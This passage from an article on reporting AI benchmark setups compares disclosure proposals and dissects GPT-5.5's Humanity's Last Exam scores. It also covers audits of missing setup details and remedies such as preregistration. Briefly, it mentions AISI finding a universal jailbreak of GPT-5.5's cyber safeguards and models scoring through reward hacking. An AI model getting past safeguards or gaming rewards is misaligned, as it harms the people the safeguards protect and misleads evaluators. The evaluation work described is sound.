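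### Where the three proposals differ

OpenAI starts from the claim being made, because the right setup depends on it. Zhang and colleagues want a card with every benchmark submission, whatever claim people later make from the score, so their card has no line for the claim. The card also covers computation only indirectly, through limits on steps and time. A provider could run several attempts in parallel inside its own service without changing the customer's harness. The card might then look the same with and without the extra attempts, but a report of the computation would show the difference.

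They also differ on whether evaluators may withhold details. OpenAI allows it for security or confidentiality, but Zhang and colleagues warn that omitting any field makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. The ICML paper calls its protocol a minimum standard for scientific credibility.

The largest gap is human work, which OpenAI's six items don't mention and the Harness Card covers only at the points where a person must approve an action. An author could complete both without disclosing that people had spent a week preparing the task or had discarded 57 failed attempts. The form therefore has a separate line for human work. It also has one for exclusions, because a list of what was counted doesn't show whether the author considered the rest.

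### The form filled in for GPT-5.5

The ICML paper's main example is a pair of scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2%. OpenAI describes Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. According to the paper, both scores appear on leaderboards under the name "GPT-5.5".

The entries below come from OpenAI's April 2026 launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, and from OpenAI's description of Pro. "Undisclosed" means neither source gives the information for this test.

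| Line | GPT-5.5, 41.4% | GPT-5.5 Pro, 57.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Undisclosed, though the table compares models | Undisclosed, though the table compares models |
| Tested system | "xhigh" reasoning effort, no tools; harness and test date undisclosed | "xhigh" effort, parallel compute, tools; which tools, harness, test date and method of combining attempts undisclosed |
| Budget | Undisclosed; list price $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens | Undisclosed, including the number of parallel attempts; list price $30 and $180 |
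| Human work | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Safeguards | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Exclusions | The ChatGPT product, whose output may differ slightly from the research setup; others undisclosed | The same |
| Validity checks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, including any check for answers found online |

The launch page came out five weeks before the playbook, which in any case addresses outside evaluators, so OpenAI broke no rule of its own. It also did better than the leaderboards, because its table lists the two systems separately and labels the use of tools. The table even includes the two scores missing from the ICML paper's comparison:

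| | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% | 14.1 |
| Gain from Pro | 1.7 | 5.0 | |

The 15.8-point difference combines the effects of adding tools and switching to Pro. If tools are added first, they account for 10.8 points and Pro for 5.0. If the switch to Pro comes first, Pro accounts for 1.7 points and tools for 14.1. Tools therefore account for 68% to 89% of the difference. The ICML paper is right that the 15.8 points aren't an improvement in the model, but most of them come from tools rather than parallel computation.

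Each score supports an accurate headline:

- "GPT-5.5 answers 41.4% of Humanity's Last Exam without tools, OpenAI reports"
- "GPT-5.5 Pro answers 57.2% of Humanity's Last Exam with tools and parallel computing, OpenAI reports"

Neither headline supports the claim that GPT-5.5 Pro is 15.8 points better than GPT-5.5. For a customer who already uses tools, the relevant gain is 5.0 points, at six times the price per token. The second headline also needs some caution while the validity line is blank, because Humanity's Last Exam is a public benchmark and a model that can search the web might find some answers instead of working them out.

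The same distinction applies to safety results. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. That may be reasonable, but a form for Pro's safety score should name GPT-5.5 as the tested system wherever OpenAI used GPT-5.5's results instead.

### How often reports leave out the setup

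The ICML paper also reports a pilot audit of 26 entries across 11 benchmarks and describes undisclosed system-level composition as "pervasive". Its abstract gives no rate, and a pilot averaging fewer than three entries per benchmark couldn't reliably establish one.

In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report a much larger audit of academic papers. They found 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and obtained readable full texts for 4,766. They used an AI model to extract the details.

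| What the paper states | Share of papers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode on or off, in the full text | 21.2% | 111 of 524 |
| Date of the test, in the full text | 18.4% | 877 of 4,757 |
| Use of tools, in the full text | 5.6% | |
| Reasoning mode on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% | 23 of 1,044 |
| Every setting that applies, in the full text | 1.18% | 36 of 3,052 |

The rows on reasoning and tools include only papers whose main model had the feature. The figure for tools probably overstates the confusion, because a paper that never mentions tools most likely used none. Silence about reasoning is harder to interpret, because the default setting varies between products. The share of papers that disclose every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

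Missing dates made the audit's own main result less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor used an index from Epoch AI to measure how far the best model tested in each of 12,668 papers trailed the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and enough other data, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may have been done more carefully in other ways too, so the smaller figure can't simply be treated as a correction of the larger one.

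Reports outside academic journals also have gaps. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covers 134,652 reported scores and finds that 78% are missing at least one applicable setup detail. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and the decoding settings, which control how a model chooses each word. The 78% can't be compared directly with the nearly 99% of academic papers that report their setup incompletely, because the two audits use different checklists.

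### Keeping a series comparable

Benchmarks occasionally need new tasks and better software, and each change can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 shows how to handle such a change. METR expanded its set of tasks and moved its tests from the Vivaria framework to Inspect. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. The version number also helps readers see which estimates can be compared.

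When tasks and software change at the same time, rerunning the models gives a consistent new series of scores but doesn't show why a score changed. An evaluator can find out by also running the old tasks in the new software. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, the difference between the original score and this one comes from the software, and the difference between this one and the new score comes from the tasks.

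Sometimes a company has withdrawn an old model, and nobody can rerun it. The evaluator can then use a model tested in both setups as a link. In this invented example, model B is the link:

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, since withdrawn | 40 | |
| Model B | 50 | 58 |
| Model C, new | | 64 |

C's new score is 24 points higher than A's old one, but the change of setup alone raised B's score by 8 points. Progress within each setup was 10 points from A to B and 6 from B to C, for a total of 16. This total assumes that the new setup would also have added 8 points to A's score, which may be wrong because a harness can help one model far more than another. The evaluator should therefore rerun several old models in the new setup. If their scores change by very different amounts, it is better to end the old series and start a new one.

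Budgets raise a similar problem, because newer models can often make use of more tokens than older ones. METR distinguishes three measures:

- The score at a fixed level of spending is easy to compare, but at a high level every model may score near the top, which hides the differences between them.
- The score at a plateau shows what a model can do when more spending would add little, but some models never reach a plateau.
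- The spending needed to reach a fixed score shows how quickly a given ability is getting cheaper.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against computation and controlling for the range of computation when comparing generations of models. Readers can work out any of the three measures from the curve. An evaluator who can measure only one point per model should at least keep the budget rule constant and state it.

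Scoring rules need the same care. If an evaluator starts removing successes obtained by reward hacking, it has to review the older models' runs in the same way. Otherwise a new model could appear worse only because the evaluator checked its runs more closely.

### Checking a published result

A reader should first write the claim as one sentence, then fill in the other six lines from the original source, since news reports and leaderboards often leave out the qualifications. Four faults cause many of the problems, and each has a visible sign.

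| Fault | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The report names a model, but the evaluator tested a system | One model name has two scores on the same benchmark, or tools appear only in a footnote | Put the setup into the claim |
| A ratio has no denominator | A percentage or multiple appears without "of what" | Find the count, or drop the ratio |
| Two results come from different boundaries | Their forms differ in more than the feature that gets the credit | Find a matching pair, or call it a comparison of whole systems |
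| The boundary moved between releases | The benchmark has a new version, harness or footnote, and nobody retested the old models | Use rerun scores, or mark a break in the series |

The two GPT-5.5 scores reported under one name are an example of the first fault. A broader version is common in academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although every paper tested particular models in particular setups.

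The second mistake is also easy to make when reading their audit. Someone who reads that it measured 12,668 papers and that 21.2% disclosed the reasoning mode may think that about 2,700 papers did. The correct number is 111, because the percentage applies to 524 papers.

OpenAI's launch table can illustrate the third. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2% with tools, 10.3 points above Claude Opus 4.7's 46.9% without them. When both have tools, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 2.5 points, and when neither does, Claude leads by 3.8. Even the 2.5-point lead isn't a controlled comparison unless the tools and budgets were alike, and the table doesn't show whether they were.

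The fourth fault can turn almost no progress into a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% without tools, so a chart that put GPT-5.5 Pro's 57.2% next to it would show a rise of 17.4 points in one release. The matched comparisons range from a rise of 1.6 points to a fall of 1.5:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no tools | 39.8% | 41.4% | +1.6 |
| Standard, with tools | 52.1% | 52.2% | +0.1 |
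| Pro, no tools | 42.7% | 43.1% | +0.4 |
| Pro, with tools | 58.7% | 57.2% | −1.5 |

Most published results will still leave several lines blank. For each blank, the reader can ask whether any plausible entry would reverse the claim. If one would, the reader should narrow the claim or set it aside until the author supplies the information. For example, the number of runs behind each score matters to a claim that GPT-5.5 with tools beats GPT-5.4 with tools, because the lead is only 0.1 points and chance could easily produce it. The number of runs matters much less to the claim that tools help GPT-5.5, because the difference there is 10.8 points.

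### Secrecy, cost and clutter

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that stored and reused the pattern. Publishing that harness would help attackers, but a report can state that the testers built a custom harness, how much effort they were allowed, and how often the attack worked without revealing the pattern.

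Trade secrets justify fewer omissions than companies may think. A rival learns little from being told that tools were on or that each question cost $2. If the details really are sensitive, an independent auditor can examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a position paper by Guoheng Sun and colleagues (ICML 2026), proposes an auditing framework for the hidden reasoning steps and model calls that customers pay for but can't check. The framework would verify these operations without exposing the provider's internal methods. The paper is about overcharging, but similar checks could confirm the token count behind a benchmark score. A security exception without an outside check would be too easy to abuse, because the company that wants to hide a weak setup would also decide what is confidential.

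Cost can justify running fewer tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out a description of the test that was run. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their core disclosure (the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on) takes about 500 characters, or two sentences, and an evaluator already knows this information. Extra runs do cost money, though sometimes not much. Zhang and colleagues' full grid of three models and three harnesses took 1,800 runs and cost $215.79, or about 12 cents a run, excluding staff time. Their minimum design of two models and two harnesses would cost about $96 at the same average rate. One pass through the ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000, so adding a second harness there would be expensive. Evaluators should always disclose the setup they used, but they need to pay for additional setups only when their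 claim depends on them.

A full Harness Card can obscure the result. The specification of Zhang and colleagues' three harnesses runs to more than twenty rows, and few people deciding whether to buy a product will read it. Reporting the setup in layers avoids this problem. The headline names the system, the next sentence gives the budget and the most important exclusion, the seven-line form appears below the result, and the harness details go in an appendix.

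Even a well-laid-out disclosure can mislead, because a company can try twenty harnesses, pick the most flattering and describe it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop this. One protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their choices before they see any results. In another paper on the ICML list, Michelle Vaccaro proposes it for behavioural experiments with AI agents, which are so cheap to rerun that researchers can easily change the model or the prompt until they get the result they want. Another protection is to publish the result for every question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that nobody can tell from total scores alone whether a benchmark measures what it should. For a private benchmark, the evaluator can publish results by question number and keep the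 questions secret.

### Reporting two boundaries

When a single boundary would mislead some readers, the evaluator can report two, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that evaluators should report the model's own contribution separately in tests of hacking ability, because a combined score for a model and its scaffold doesn't measure the model. In its experiment with a small model of 1.2 billion parameters, the scaffold was responsible for nearly all of the recall (the share of planted weaknesses that the system found). A regulator who saw only the combined score might restrict the model and leave the more important component freely available.

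The two boundaries should preferably differ in only one respect. Comparing GPT-5.5 with and without tools is useful because the 10.8-point difference has one stated cause. Comparing GPT-5.5 without tools to Pro with tools is less useful because it changes both the model and the tools, so readers need the other two scores to interpret the difference. Even in a good comparison, the difference applies only to the model tested, since tools raised Pro's score by 14.1 points.

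Two scores also let advertisers and critics choose which to quote. The evaluator can limit selective quoting by stating which score supports the main claim and printing both scores wherever the result appears, including in charts and press releases. A second boundary isn't always worth the space. A company choosing between two finished products needs their scores at a price it can afford, and a score for the bare model would only distract it. A safety evaluator usually needs two scores, one with safeguards off and one with them on.
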